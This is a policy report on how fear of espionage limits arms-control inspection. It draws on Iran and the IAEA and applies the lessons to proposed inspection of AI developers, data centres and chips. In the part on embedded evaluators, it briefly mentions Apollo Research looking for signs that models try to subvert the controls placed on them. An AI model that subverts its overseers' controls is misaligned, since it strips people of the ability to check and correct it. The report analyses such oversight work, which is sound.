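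### The trade-off between transparency and security

Their mathematical model has two states. One might arm, and the other wants to prevent that. A round goes as follows:

1. The worried state either acts against its rival or offers a settlement of their disputes. Acting can mean invasion, air strikes, sanctions or an arms build-up, and it ends the game.
2. The rival decides whether to open itself to monitoring, then accepts or rejects the offer. Rejection also leads to conflict.
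3. If the rival accepts, it decides whether to spend money on new weapons. The attempt may fail, and it can try again in a later round.
4. The worried state receives a signal of whether its rival tried to arm. The signal can miss cheating but never gives a false alarm, and it is more reliable if the rival is open to monitoring.

Monitoring also changes what would happen in a war. Inspectors may notice weak points, recruit sources or gather targeting data, so the state that admits them may do worse in a conflict and its enemy better. If τ is the chance that monitoring catches an attempt to arm, a deal with inspection is possible only when

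minimum for transparency ≤ τ ≤ maximum for security

A deal needs enough inspection that cheating isn't worthwhile, but not so much that the inspecting state would gain more by attacking with what it had learned than by keeping the deal. If the level needed to deter cheating is already high enough to make attacking the better choice, no level of inspection will work.

The minimum information needed to verify compliance rises if a state could arm quickly or if the new weapon would matter a great deal. The maximum a state can safely reveal falls if the inspected places hold other secrets. If inspection revealed only whether a state was complying, a deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat. States can also do without inspectors if their own satellites and spies provide the minimum information.

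In an online appendix, Coe and Vaynman point out that without a deal, the state in the model shuts monitors out to protect its prospects in a war. The state is arming, but it doesn't need to hide this because its rival already expects it. The rival therefore learns nothing new about weapons from the refusal.

Their historical cases fit the theory fairly well. Between the world wars the great powers agreed to limit battleships, which spies could count in the shipyards, but not armies or aircraft, which would have needed inspectors. Britain opposed inspection partly because it would have exposed how little war material the country had, which the First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard". In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union accepted inspectors under the INF Treaty, which banned their land-based intermediate-range missiles. By then the United States had dropped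 its demand for inspections "anytime anywhere" and devised a sensor that could tell whether a missile leaving a factory was of the banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones.

Coe and Vaynman also apply the theory to the 2015 nuclear deal, which provided for close monitoring of Iran's enrichment plants but not of its military bases, where inspectors might have picked up targeting information. This slightly oversimplifies the deal, because the Additional Protocol let inspectors request access to places outside the declared plants, and the plants themselves turned out to be targets. Coe and Vaynman cite a 2015 newspaper article by Austin Long titled "If You Really Want to Bomb Iran, Take the Deal".

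### Objections and later work

Other writers, such as Weisiger (2024) in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, argue that rivals must first want a deal and that the monitoring problem comes second. The great powers do not want a deal at present, partly because no recent crisis has frightened them enough and partly because each would like to trade arms control for concessions elsewhere. Safer inspections would not make them want one.

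NIPP (2026), an occasional paper from the National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank sceptical of arms control, goes further. It argues that hostile governments will not give up weapons they consider critical to their goals, and that Washington tends to overlook violations to keep the arms control process going. In the model, good enough monitoring makes trust unnecessary, which answers the first argument. But the model also assumes that a state that detects cheating will punish it, which leaves the second unanswered.

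Vaynman's later book, *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), makes the trade-off look less fixed. It counts about 225 arms control agreements since 1713, somewhat more than the number of wars between states. It argues that agreements become more likely when political upheaval in one country leaves its rival unsure what to expect. A rival that had been certain of being cheated may then risk a deal, but only with heavy monitoring.

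Vaynman and Volpe's *Dual Use Deception* (2023) examines how two features of a technology affect the trade-off: how easily an outsider can tell its military uses from its civilian ones, and how widely armed forces and industry use it. Inspectors have to look closely when the uses are hard to tell apart, and if the technology is also in wide use, a close look reveals a lot beyond what they came to check. The study covers 24 weapon technologies and finds the worst prospects for arms control where both problems occur together, as with cyber weapons and recent drones. The only agreement it identifies in that group, the Biological Weapons Convention, has no verification system.

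They consider nuclear technology easier to inspect. A plant that makes reactor fuel can also make material for a bomb, so inspectors must go inside. But nuclear plants stand apart from the rest of the armed forces and the economy, so inspectors learn little about anything else. In 1967 West German officials feared that the Soviet Union would use Agency inspectors to steal industrial secrets, but did not mention any military risk beyond the nuclear programme.

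This argument works less well for Iran. Vaynman and Volpe acknowledge that inspection data could help an enemy target nuclear facilities, but they treat this as a modest risk because the data would be less useful against other forces. In Iran, the attackers wanted to destroy the nuclear facilities themselves, so Iran has most reason to worry about the risk that Vaynman and Volpe play down.

### How much suspicion a state can tolerate

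In Coe and Vaynman's model, both states know how much inspection would help an attacker. A real government has to guess, and it may guess wrong. A simple rule shows how its guess affects access. Suppose a state accepts inspection if

B > p × d × L

B is the benefit of accepting, such as sanctions relief or a lower risk of war. The state assigns probability p to the data reaching an attacker, d is how much the data would raise the chance of a successful attack, and L is the loss from such an attack.

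In an invented example with B = 10, L = 100 and d = 0.3, the state accepts inspectors as long as p is below 10/30, or one third. If its enemy then gets bombers that can reach the sites and lacks only precise targets, so that d doubles to 0.6, the limit falls to 10/60, or one sixth. A state that put the chance of a leak at 25% would have admitted inspectors before and would now refuse them, although the inspectors have done nothing different.

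Halving the benefit has the same effect as doubling d. With B = 5 and d = 0.3, the limit is again one sixth. When the United States left the nuclear deal in 2018, Iran lost much of what it had received for admitting inspectors. A suspicion that Iran could tolerate in 2016 might have become unacceptable by 2019 without any new evidence. War can reduce the benefit too. Inspection benefits a state by reassuring enemies who might otherwise attack, but Israel attacked Iran in June 2025 while inspectors were still working there.

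A state can also apply the rule site by site. Inspection data adds little to the chance of a successful attack on a power reactor that everyone can find on a map, but it could add a lot for a tunnel where uranium may have survived a bombing.

### How weak evidence adds up

Suspicion can grow even if no one finds proof of a leak. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a government sees a 10% chance that its inspection data is leaking. It thinks an inspected site has a 90% chance of being attacked if there is a leak and a 60% chance if there is none. By Bayes' rule, each attack multiplies the government's odds of a leak by 1.5, the ratio of those two chances.

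| Independent attacks | Odds of a leak | Probability of a leak |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 9 | 10% |
| 1 | 1.5 to 9 | 14% |
| 2 | 2.25 to 9 | 20% |
| 3 | 3.375 to 9 | 27% |

If the government will accept at most about a 17% chance of a leak, it will shut inspectors out after two attacks, even though it still thinks a leak is unlikely, with a 20% chance.

The calculation is sound only if the attacks are independent. When an enemy bombs seven sites from a single target list, the seven strikes are little more than one piece of evidence. A government that counted them separately would wrongly raise its suspicion from 10% to about 65%. Iran would likewise have to treat the June 2025 strikes as little more than one piece of evidence.

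The sites that the attackers spared are also evidence, though they are easy to forget. In this example, an inspected site has a 0.1 chance of escaping attack if there is a leak and a 0.4 chance if there is none, so each spared site divides the odds of a leak by four. A single spared site would lower the 27% in the table to about 9%, which is less than the government started with. Most of Iran's declared facilities escaped damage in June 2025. Some of them are weaker evidence than the example assumes, because attackers might avoid a working power reactor for fear of spreading radioactive material, however much they knew about it. But a fair estimate has to include the spared sites, and Eslami's argument counts only the fuel plate plant, which was hit.

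### Why an honest inspectorate can hardly clear itself

An inspectorate would deny leaking data whether or not it had, so a denial should not change anyone's estimate of the probability of a leak. An investigation that finds no leak is better evidence, but only if it had a good chance of finding one. Suppose it would find half of all leaks. A clean result then halves the odds of a leak, which lowers the 27% probability in the example to 16%. One more attack would raise the probability to 22%. The accuser must also trust the investigators, and Iran would have doubts about people who worked for the Agency or for a Western government.

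The Agency could clear itself completely only by showing that no employee had ever talked and that no one had copied a file or tapped a line, but a skilled thief might leave no trace. It also cannot publish its files to show how little they would help an attacker, because that would break the confidentiality rules it wants to prove it has kept. The attackers know where they got their information, but they have good reason to protect their sources. An intelligence service with an agent inside an Iranian plant, for example, would benefit if Iran blamed the inspectors.

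In theory, a neutral inspectorate avoids the trade-off by telling other states only whether the inspected state is complying. But this works only if the inspected state believes that its enemies have not penetrated the inspectorate. The United States reportedly penetrated the UN inspectorate in Iraq in the 1990s.

The Agency can answer a specific charge more easily than a general suspicion. After the attack on the Karaj workshop, for example, it let Iran examine a sample camera. But a general suspicion can survive even if every specific charge fails, because an accuser who finds no transmitter in a camera can still suspect that the data leaked another way, such as through a stolen laptop.

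### The loop

Once a state cuts access, inspectors can give less assurance about what it is doing. Its enemies guess at what they can't see, often assuming the worst, and the case for using force looks stronger. The threat of force makes inspection data more dangerous to the state, so it cuts access again. This cycle can continue even if no data has leaked and everyone involved is acting sensibly.

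Iraq is the clearest example. It had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, but it kept obstructing inspectors, mostly at Saddam Hussein's palaces and at sites of the Special Security Office. That office was responsible for both concealing the weapons programmes and protecting Saddam, at a time when the United States was helping his opponents try to overthrow him. In captured recordings, Saddam and his senior officials discuss whether giving in to the inspectors would endanger the regime. Senior American officials took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons. In 2002, American intelligence concluded, almost entirely from presumption, that the programmes were continuing, and the United States invaded the next year.

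Coe and Vaynman are too confident in claiming that without the trade-off, Iraq would have had no reason to refuse inspection and there would have been no war. Iraq planned to restart its programmes once sanctions ended, and Washington was already trying to bring down its government. Coe and Vaynman also argue that the Iraq Survey Group showed that thorough inspection could have settled the question, but that group searched the country for weapons after the invasion, when Saddam could no longer keep it out.

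Domestic politics can speed up the loop. Daley (2026), whose main subject is the monitoring of AI training, argues in *Proving the Negative* that when fear of spying reduces access, opponents of an agreement use the remaining uncertainty to demand stricter checks, which then revive the fear of spying. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a ban on nuclear tests, and the United States asked for seven. Daley notes that both numbers were political judgements about how much uncertainty to accept, not seismologists' estimates. The treaty signed that year left out underground tests.

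Similarly, in November 2025 the Board responded to the lack of inspections in Iran by asking for detailed reports on the country's uranium, and Iran ended the Cairo agreement. A year later the United States cited the loss of access to justify its $20 million reward, and the reward gave Iran a new reason to fear leaks.

The earlier years fit this pattern less well, because sanctions were the main reason for the 2021 cuts in access and the Board's June 2025 finding was about much older work. Fear of spying may have kept the pattern going, but there is little sign that such fear started it.

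### Fear or pretext

Espionage charges are easy to make and hard to disprove, so a government that was hiding weapons work, or wanted concessions in return for access, could make the same charges as one that feared a leak. Soviet objections to inspection during the Cold War raised the same doubt about motives. SIPRI, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, described the Soviet view that verification without disarmament was "tantamount to espionage", and saw little reason to doubt that Moscow was sincere. But by the time of the INF Treaty, according to Coe and Vaynman, Soviet political leaders had decided that the military was resisting inspectors mostly to cover up its excesses and incompetence.

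Several kinds of evidence could help to separate fear from pretext:

| Evidence | If the state fears a leak | If the charge is a pretext |
|---|---|---|
| Places it closes | Those where data would help an attacker | Those where inspectors might find banned work |
| Timing | After an attack or a breach of secrecy | After a hostile vote or before negotiations |
| What it asks for | Better protection of data | Sanctions relief, or an end to an inquiry |
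| Response to a safer method | It accepts | It finds another objection |
| Its internal records | Officials worry about spies | Officials discuss what to hide |

The places a state closes to inspectors are often the least useful evidence of its motive, because it may have both weapons secrets and legitimate security concerns at the same site. This is the case with Iran's bombed sites. It was also the case in Iraq, where the Special Security Office had to protect both weapons secrets and Saddam's safety.

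Iran seems to have made most of its cuts to inspectors' access before 2025 as bargaining moves, judging by their timing and its demands. It removed cameras in 2022 and rejected inspectors in 2023, both after political pressure. Parliament's 2020 law demanded sanctions relief, which would not stop a leak. Iran's rejection of two inspectors over the Fordow papers looks more like a response to fear of leaks, although Iran was also negotiating at the time.

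The internal records supporting the charge that Iran was hiding something cover only 2004 to 2006. They are annotated Agency papers from the stolen archive, and they contain no evidence about why Iran cut access after 2020.

Other governments can test whether fear of leaks explains Iran's refusals by offering it a safer method of inspection, rather than waiting for a stolen archive. The Agency tried this in a small way when it offered to read the new Isfahan plant's design papers in Tehran. Iran's failure to accept is only weak evidence against it, because the inspectors would still remember the plant's location and the Director General might report it to the Board, on which the United States sits. A fairer test would be an offer to tell the Board only whether the plant held nuclear material. If Iran turned that down as well, fear of a leak would be a much less convincing explanation.

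## What inspectors of AI developers would learn, and how far the Iranian case applies

No treaty gives international inspectors the right to enter an AI company or a data centre, and inspection of the kind the Agency carries out exists only in proposals. Outside experts do work inside Anthropic and OpenAI, two of the leading American developers, but only under private agreements. If a government ever accepts international inspection, the inspectors will learn things that could prompt most of the complaints Iran has made. They may also come close to model weights, which Iran's plants never contained. These are the numbers that make up a trained AI model, so anyone who copies them has the model.

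### Evaluators inside the companies

In October 2026 Anthropic began giving "employee-like access" to a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything that bears on safety, because some of it would help malicious actors and some, such as information about computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. So the evaluators see the information and publish their conclusions.

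Anthropic has given six METR researchers company laptops, office space and access to internal tools, according to Syzov (2026), writing in Ukrainian for the news site InternetUA. Anthropic can't block their reports, but it can make them remove certain kinds of information, including customer data and the architecture of its models. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified.

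These removals can be extensive. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) freely gives its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove information that could speed up other developers. Iran would like the Agency to be as discreet in its reports. The drawback is that readers have to take METR's word for much of what it found.

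OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (16 November 2026) named METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce as the four assessors. Apollo Research will have six people inside OpenAI for four months, looking for signs that models try to subvert the controls on them, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee level" access, but the pilot appears much more restrictive, as NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported.

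Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms of a six-week pilot that was due to start in early December. OpenAI must approve each member of the team and decides whether to grant requests for more access. It can ask for redactions, and Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The full findings go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

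OpenAI therefore has more control over its assessors than Iran has over the Agency. Iran can reject an inspector, but it can't edit the Director General's report, which goes to governments hostile to Iran, whereas the unredacted Transluce report goes to people who oversee OpenAI. OpenAI's terms protect its secrets fairly well, but they would not work for a treaty, because a rival government would hardly trust a report if the inspected party had approved the inspectors and removed some of the evidence.

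Companies can also refuse a government access. Anthropic declined to let the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, test its Claude Mythos 5.1 model before release, according to *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026), which cites the Financial Times. The decision caused concern in the British government.

### Security scares and an alleged leak

Attackers have already targeted evaluators who hold developers' secrets. In August, METR (2026) disclosed two incidents. In one, an attacker stole a key in March and used about $600,000 worth of computing credits over three weeks. The key gave access only to AI models that were already public.

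The second incident could have been more serious. In May, hackers probed METR's systems and tried to trick its staff into revealing passwords. They seemed to want money and may have been looking for access to the most advanced models. At the time, METR had accidentally left some sensitive model data accessible through a public website. The hackers tried that part of the site in passing but apparently missed the flaw, which an independent researcher then reported.

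METR believes nobody took sensitive information in either incident. But it holds some information that a rival developer or foreign government would want, including details of how companies design and train their models. A state intelligence service would probably be more patient than these hackers. Theft from an evaluator is therefore a plausible route for a leak, in the sense used for Iran's charges, though nobody has shown that secrets left METR this way.

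METR also tries to guard against careless talk. Under the rules METR (2026) described in February, it gives each unreleased model an animal codename, such as "playful-panda", and only the researchers who work on a model may see what it writes. It warns staff that even saying they don't have access to something can reveal information. Similarly, the Agency can reveal what it knows by asking Iran a question.

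OpenAI fired three of its own safety researchers in the autumn of 2026 for a "breach of trust", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). An internal investigation had found that they mishandled sensitive information, some of which may have gone to an outside AI safety organisation, according to reports cited in Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (2026).

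The researchers dispute the dismissals and accuse OpenAI of putting corporate interests before safety. Dent (2026) reports in *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* that they warned of a "chilling" effect on other employees. Outsiders can't easily tell whether OpenAI punished a leak or got rid of critics. Iran's rejections of inspectors raise the same doubt about motive. If the researchers are right about the chilling effect, evaluators will also learn less, since they get much of the information they need by talking to staff.

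### What has been proposed

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes an International AI Agency modelled on the IAEA. Like the IAEA, it would spread the benefits of the technology and check that states follow the rules. It would start by testing models, then help write safeguards and monitor compliance, and try out inspections of data centres only in its fifth phase. Belfield expects such institutions to take years or decades to build.

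The reward for joining would be access to the most advanced chips, which a state could not import without a certified system of AI regulation. This arrangement resembles the 2015 nuclear deal and has the same weakness. If the exporting countries stopped supplying the chips for an unrelated reason, the inspected state would have less to gain from keeping the inspectors. A state that made its own advanced chips would have little to gain from joining.

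*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024), an early catalogue of what inspectors might do, covers ten ways to detect unauthorised data centres or training runs. Five need no permission from the suspected state: satellite images, informants, energy monitoring, customs records and financial records. Three are inspections of data centres, chip factories and AI developers. The last two rely on the chips. In one, chips would report their location, and in the other, they would raise an alarm if someone used them for a banned purpose.

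Wasil and colleagues treat the Agency as a precedent but do not discuss Iran's accusations, so the comparison in the last column below is this report's inference from their list and the Iranian record.

| What inspectors would examine | What outsiders could learn without them | Closest Iranian charge |
|---|---|---|
| Site, power supply and cooling | Location and rough size | Layouts: the fuel plate plant at Isfahan |
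| Number and type of chips | A rough estimate | Damage assessment: the centrifuge counts |
| Chip activity logs and automatic reports | Very little | Monitoring devices: the cameras at Karaj |
| Security measures | Very little | Layouts: the papers from Fordow |
| Code and training records | Very little | None |
| Key staff | Many of the names | Names: the murdered scientists |

### Sites, power and chips

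An attacker could find a large data centre without an inspector's help. Satellite images can show its cooling equipment, and infrared images can show the heat from its chips. Belfield estimates that the largest training run of 2030 could need 5 gigawatts of power, about as much as a city of a million people. Wasil and colleagues point out that an owner could put the building underground or pump the heat into a lake, but hiding a site of that size would be difficult.

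Power use also gives a rough chip count. If a data centre draws 100 megawatts and each chip, with its share of the cooling and other equipment, uses 2 kilowatts, the site has about 50,000 chips. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, together they could carry out 10²⁶ operations in about 58 days. Several governments have used 10²⁶ operations as a threshold for closer regulation of an AI model.

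All these figures except the threshold are invented, and a real estimate would be uncertain. If the power per chip could be between 1.5 and 2.5 kilowatts, the site might have between 40,000 and 67,000 chips. The total power also doesn't show whether the chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions. Inspectors could establish both the number of chips and their use by checking serial numbers and activity logs.

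An exact count could help a saboteur judge the effect of an attack. If someone secretly damaged a data centre's chips, as Stuxnet damaged centrifuges at Natanz, the next inspection report might show how many had stopped working. Abbasi-Davani complained in 2012 that the Agency's reports helped saboteurs in this way. The complaint would apply to AI only if inspection reports gave figures for each site and appeared often enough to show a sudden drop.

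Information about the inside of the building is more sensitive. Stuxnet's makers needed to know which industrial controllers ran the centrifuges, and the Agency apparently never learned this. A data centre also depends on controllers to run its cooling and power supply, and if the cooling fails, its chips will overheat or shut down. Wasil and colleagues don't propose inspecting the controllers, but an inspector walking through the plant rooms could read the maker's name on a controller cabinet, and one checking the site's security might have to examine the controllers' network.

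A report on a developer's security measures would help a thief even if it contained no secrets about AI. When Belfield wrote in 2024, no company met the third of five security levels defined by RAND, an American research organisation. A company at that level can probably stop criminal gangs and disloyal insiders, but not the most capable states. If an inspector recorded how a developer fell short, an intruder could use the record to decide where to start.

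### Devices, code and people

Monitoring devices might cause more suspicion in a data centre than they did in Iran. After the attack on the Karaj workshop, Grossi could answer Iran's suspicions by pointing out that the cameras there had no way to send data. That answer wouldn't work for a chip designed to report its own location, because the chip has to send data. The inspected state would have to trust that the chip reported only what the treaty allowed, and it would probably want to examine the design. If it learned enough to fake the chip's reports, the other side would stop trusting those reports.

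AI developers fear that inspectors will take their product, and the Iranian case has no close equivalent. Inspectors can't carry off a useful amount of enriched uranium unnoticed, and the Agency files that would do the most damage if leaked would help someone attack a plant or cheat an inspection. A developer's code and training records, however, would help a rival build a better model. Anthropic gave that reason for redacting parts of METR's assessment.

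An inspection need not include the weights, since inspectors don't need them to count chips or read activity logs. The risk grows if the treaty also limits what a model can do, because testers may then need close access to the model. Belfield thinks government testers might sometimes need the weights.

AI researchers would be easier to identify than Iran's nuclear scientists were, because they often publish under their own names. But inspectors would also learn who was unhappy if they interviewed key staff about their security concerns, as Wasil and colleagues propose. A foreign intelligence service that obtained the interview notes would learn which employees knew the most and which were angry with their employer. It might try to recruit those employees, which would take less effort than killing them and be harder to detect. An AI developer could then accuse the inspectorate of helping the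 recruiters, much as Iran accused the Agency over its interviews in 2012, and the charge would be just as hard to disprove.

### Sabotage as a deterrent

Some strategists already recommend that states prepare to sabotage each other's AI projects. The best-known such proposal is in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang. Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit. Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang founded the data company Scale AI.

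"Superintelligence Strategy" argues that a state with far more capable AI than anyone else could dominate or disarm its rivals, so the rivals would interfere with the project before it succeeded. They would degrade a training run through a covert cyberattack or, if that failed, strike the data centre. If every state expects this, none has much reason to try for dominance. The paper calls the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and argues that it already roughly describes the position of the great powers.

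This deterrent depends on a government knowing whether a rival's project has become dangerous and how to stop it. Inspectors could show that a data centre was doing ordinary commercial work, which would remove the reason to attack. But the same visit could also help the government learn how to stop a project. The Agency's centrifuge counts could have served both purposes in Iran.

Critics such as Peter Wildeford, an American AI policy analyst, doubt that the threat of sabotage would work. Nobody has agreed on what would count as a bid for dominance, whereas a nuclear attack is unmistakable. Rivals may not be able to see progress that comes from better software. Sabotage might cause only a short delay, and the victim might retaliate and start a war. Supporters can reply that a delay may be enough if it gives time to negotiate, and that governments would consider sabotage in such a crisis even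 without a written doctrine.

Events in Iran give some support to the critics. The attacks of June 2025 badly damaged the enrichment plants but left the fate of the highly enriched uranium unknown. A similar attack on an AI developer might leave the attacker even less certain of what had survived, because a model, unlike a stock of uranium, can be copied and kept in several countries at once. Bombing a data centre would destroy chips and interrupt training, but the weights might survive elsewhere, and the victim would have a strong reason to expel the inspectors.

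### Where the two cases differ

The simple rule used earlier for Iran, B > p × d × L, weighed the benefit of inspection against the risk that leaked data would help an attacker. It needs one more term for AI, because stolen weights are useful at once, even if no attack follows. If T is the loss from the theft itself, the rule becomes

B > p × (d × L + T)

With the earlier invented numbers, B = 10, d = 0.3 and L = 100, the state would accept up to a one-third chance of a leak. If the inspectors can also reach something whose theft would do 50 units of harm, the limit falls to 10/80, or one eighth. A state that would admit nuclear inspectors at a 20% risk of a leak would refuse inspectors with this wider access at the same risk.

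The limit depends heavily on what the inspectors can reach. Suppose they only count chips, and anyone can see the building in satellite images. An attacker would learn little from a leak, so d might be 0.05. There would be nothing to steal, so T would be zero. The right side of the rule is then 5 even if a leak is certain, and the state should accept inspection. The visibility of large data centres is therefore the most helpful difference from Iran, where tunnels and underground halls hid much of what mattered.

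The leading AI states can also retaliate. Israel and the United States could bomb Iran without risking a nuclear response, but the United States and China both have nuclear weapons, so each would hesitate to bomb the other's data centres. If fear of retaliation lowers d from 0.3 to 0.1 in the example with T = 50, the limit rises only from one eighth to one sixth, because most of the possible loss now comes from theft. Retaliation also works poorly against theft, because the victim may not know who did it. The victim may not even notice the theft, since a thief who copies a file leaves the original in place.

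Private ownership probably makes suspicion of inspectors worse. Iran's government runs the plants that the Agency inspects, and it fears foreign governments. An AI company would have to worry about competitors too, some of them in the same country. An inspector might join a rival a year later and remember which methods worked. OpenAI's protocol for its assessors has a heading on "cool off periods", which suggests that the company has considered this risk, and Anthropic says that evaluators shouldn't hold shares in the company they evaluate. A government could sign a treaty requiring companies to admit inspectors, but the companies would suffer much of the harm from a leak and could lobby against the treaty.

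Unlike nuclear plants, data centres also mix different kinds of work. A large data centre may serve banks, hospitals and an army from the same building, so a close look at its activity logs could reveal a great deal unrelated to the treaty. By Vaynman and Volpe's reasoning, this makes AI a harder case for inspection than uranium.

On the other hand, the industry is small. Belfield counts only five to ten companies that matter for the most advanced AI. Many steps in AI chip production have only one to three suppliers, compared with 6 to 59 for each export-controlled nuclear good. Inspectors could learn how many chips exist by counting them at the factories, without entering any developer's office. Chip makers have secrets too, but few of these would help anyone steal a model or bomb a data centre.

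Another difference is how long stolen information stays useful. Iran can't move the halls at Fordow, so a stolen drawing of them could help an attacker for decades, but a stolen AI model loses much of its value when a better one comes out. That is some comfort to a company, but less to a government that believes it is in a race, because it may be trying to protect a lead of a few months.

Inspection between the United States and China could also be mutual, with each country's inspectors working in the other's data centres. If either country suspected a leak, it could expel the other's inspectors. Iran had no such leverage over Israel and could respond to a suspected leak only by restricting the Agency.

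Belfield's scheme would also cover countries that import their chips, and some of them would be in a much weaker position. A country with large data centres, a hostile neighbour and no nuclear weapons could not deter an air strike or send inspectors to the neighbour in return. It would have most of Iran's reasons for suspicion and might lose its chip supply if it acted on that suspicion.

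## Ways to protect inspection data, tested against the Iranian record

Iran and the Agency have tried several ways of keeping inspection data from an attacker, and designers of AI treaties now propose many of the same ones. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit, want governments to halt work towards superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at every mental task. Their paper, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), contains a full draft treaty. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require any cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips to be in a declared building that inspectors can enter. An Executive Council, at first just the United States and China, would oversee a technical body that does the daily work.

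In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023), Baker found that states had accepted serious risks to their secrets. The United States and the Soviet Union even told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. In another of Baker's examples, states let cameras and inspectors near sensitive centrifuge designs, but that example is less reassuring now that attackers have bombed Iran's inspected centrifuge halls. Baker concluded that fear of spying need not prevent AI inspection if engineers first find ways to check chips without exposing what runs on them.

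### Keeping data on site

Inspectors can often read sensitive material without taking it away. Under the draft, a developer planning a training run of between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations must show its training code and data to the technical body's staff. The staff read it under supervision, a log records their access, and they may not carry data or storage devices out of the building.

Iran already had a similar right for its most sensitive drawings, but in May 2025 two inspectors took pages about Fordow to Vienna. If that was an oversight, as the Agency says, a search at the exit would probably have found the pages. Hosts took such precautions under START I, the 1991 treaty on American and Soviet long-range nuclear weapons. According to Baker, they escorted inspectors throughout a visit and controlled their travel.

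Keeping the secret from inspectors altogether is safer still. Under New START, the 2010 successor treaty, inspectors counted the warheads on a missile through a soft cover that hid the design. The draft has a possible equivalent for AI, which is to connect chips with slow cables. Training a model requires chips to exchange data much faster than running a finished one does, so slow cables would largely prevent training, and an inspector could check them without reading any code. Baker also suggests chips that keep a tamper-evident log of their activity, but says ways of checking chips without exposing private data need more research.

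With such methods, a site might have to release only a yes or no answer, for example to whether any training run had exceeded the limit. This protects against a real leak, because the inspectorate's files would contain little worth stealing. But the treaty would have to fix the questions in advance. If a government could keep asking whether Iran had more than a certain amount of uranium, changing the amount each time, it could narrow a stock of up to 512 kg to within 1 kg in nine questions, since each answer halves the range.

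Even one answer from inspectors can reveal too much. If they confirmed that uranium had survived in a particular tunnel, an attacker would know where to bomb. A single answer for the whole country would reveal less. According to *Is There a Way to Rebuild IAEA Safeguards in Iran?* (Rauf, 2025), the Agency has an accurate count of Iran's tagged uranium cylinders from before the June 2025 strikes. Inspectors could check the cylinders against that count and report only whether all the highly enriched uranium was there. Iran would still have to trust the inspectors not to reveal where they had been, or keep them from learning the location.

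### Equipment that both sides can examine

Under START I, the host checked the inspectors' equipment and supplied some of it. The inspectors could then test the equipment, for example on objects with known properties, to make sure nobody had sabotaged it.

Iran got a version of this when it examined a sample camera in December 2021. Letting the host pick cameras at random would be more convincing. Suppose inspectors bring ten cameras and the host picks three to take apart. If one of the ten contains a transmitter, the host has a 30% chance of finding it. If five do, the chance of finding at least one is about 92%.

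Examining equipment after use also matters. A rule that both sides seal damaged equipment before anyone moves it would have prevented much of the argument over the memory missing from one of the Karaj cameras. Similarly, if Iran and the Agency had jointly searched inspectors at the door and signed a record, Iran could have produced that record when an Iranian politician spoke of chips in inspectors' shoes.

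Joint examination of a device can stop it from leaking data and can also calm an unfounded fear that it does. It does not prevent leaks through a disloyal analyst in Vienna or a report to the Board.

Taking a device apart would also be less reassuring for some of the devices in the draft, which allows for a remote switch that would let the Executive Council disable chips if it couldn't verify how their owner was using them. A host that took such a chip apart would find that the switch it feared was part of the design. Scher and colleagues expect secure monitoring hardware to take another two to five years to develop, and they want inspectors at the sites until then.

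### Recordings that the host keeps

Under the February 2021 arrangement, Iran kept the Agency's recordings. This protected against a real leak, but the Agency never saw the footage. A better arrangement could let the host keep the recordings but have inspectors watch them inside the country on fixed dates, perhaps a month late, when they would be less useful to someone planning a raid. Keeping two copies in different buildings, under both sides' seals, would protect the footage from a single bomb. The host could still refuse to show the recordings, but it would then be breaking a rule on a known date, whereas Iran could bargain with the footage.

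### Limits on refusing inspectors

Iran can reject any inspector without giving a reason. The draft gives hosts a similar power over the teams that carry out "challenge inspections", which are visits to suspected secret sites. Both the inspected country and the country that asked for the visit must approve the team. The host must open the site within 24 hours of the Council's decision, so the technical body keeps lists of approved inspectors to avoid delay. A country can face at most 20 such visits a year.

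The two leading powers, the United States and China, have a much stronger protection. The Council must approve each challenge inspection by consensus, so either country could block a visit to its own sites, which a country outside the Council could not do.

Refusing an inspector stops a leak only if that inspector is the source. Otherwise the host feels less suspicious, but the inspectorate loses experience. One way to limit that loss would be to let the host refuse a yearly quota of inspectors without giving reasons, and have a neutral panel hear its evidence for any further refusals. With 120 approved inspectors and a quota of 5%, a host could reject six a year without giving reasons. Iran's two refusals over the Fordow papers would have been within that quota, but its rejection of 38 inspectors in 2007 would have exceeded it.

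A simple quota on refusals might not have stopped Iran from rejecting some of the Agency's best enrichment experts in 2023. The quota would have to apply separately to each speciality, so that a host couldn't use all six refusals on centrifuge experts.

### Secrecy duties and leak investigations

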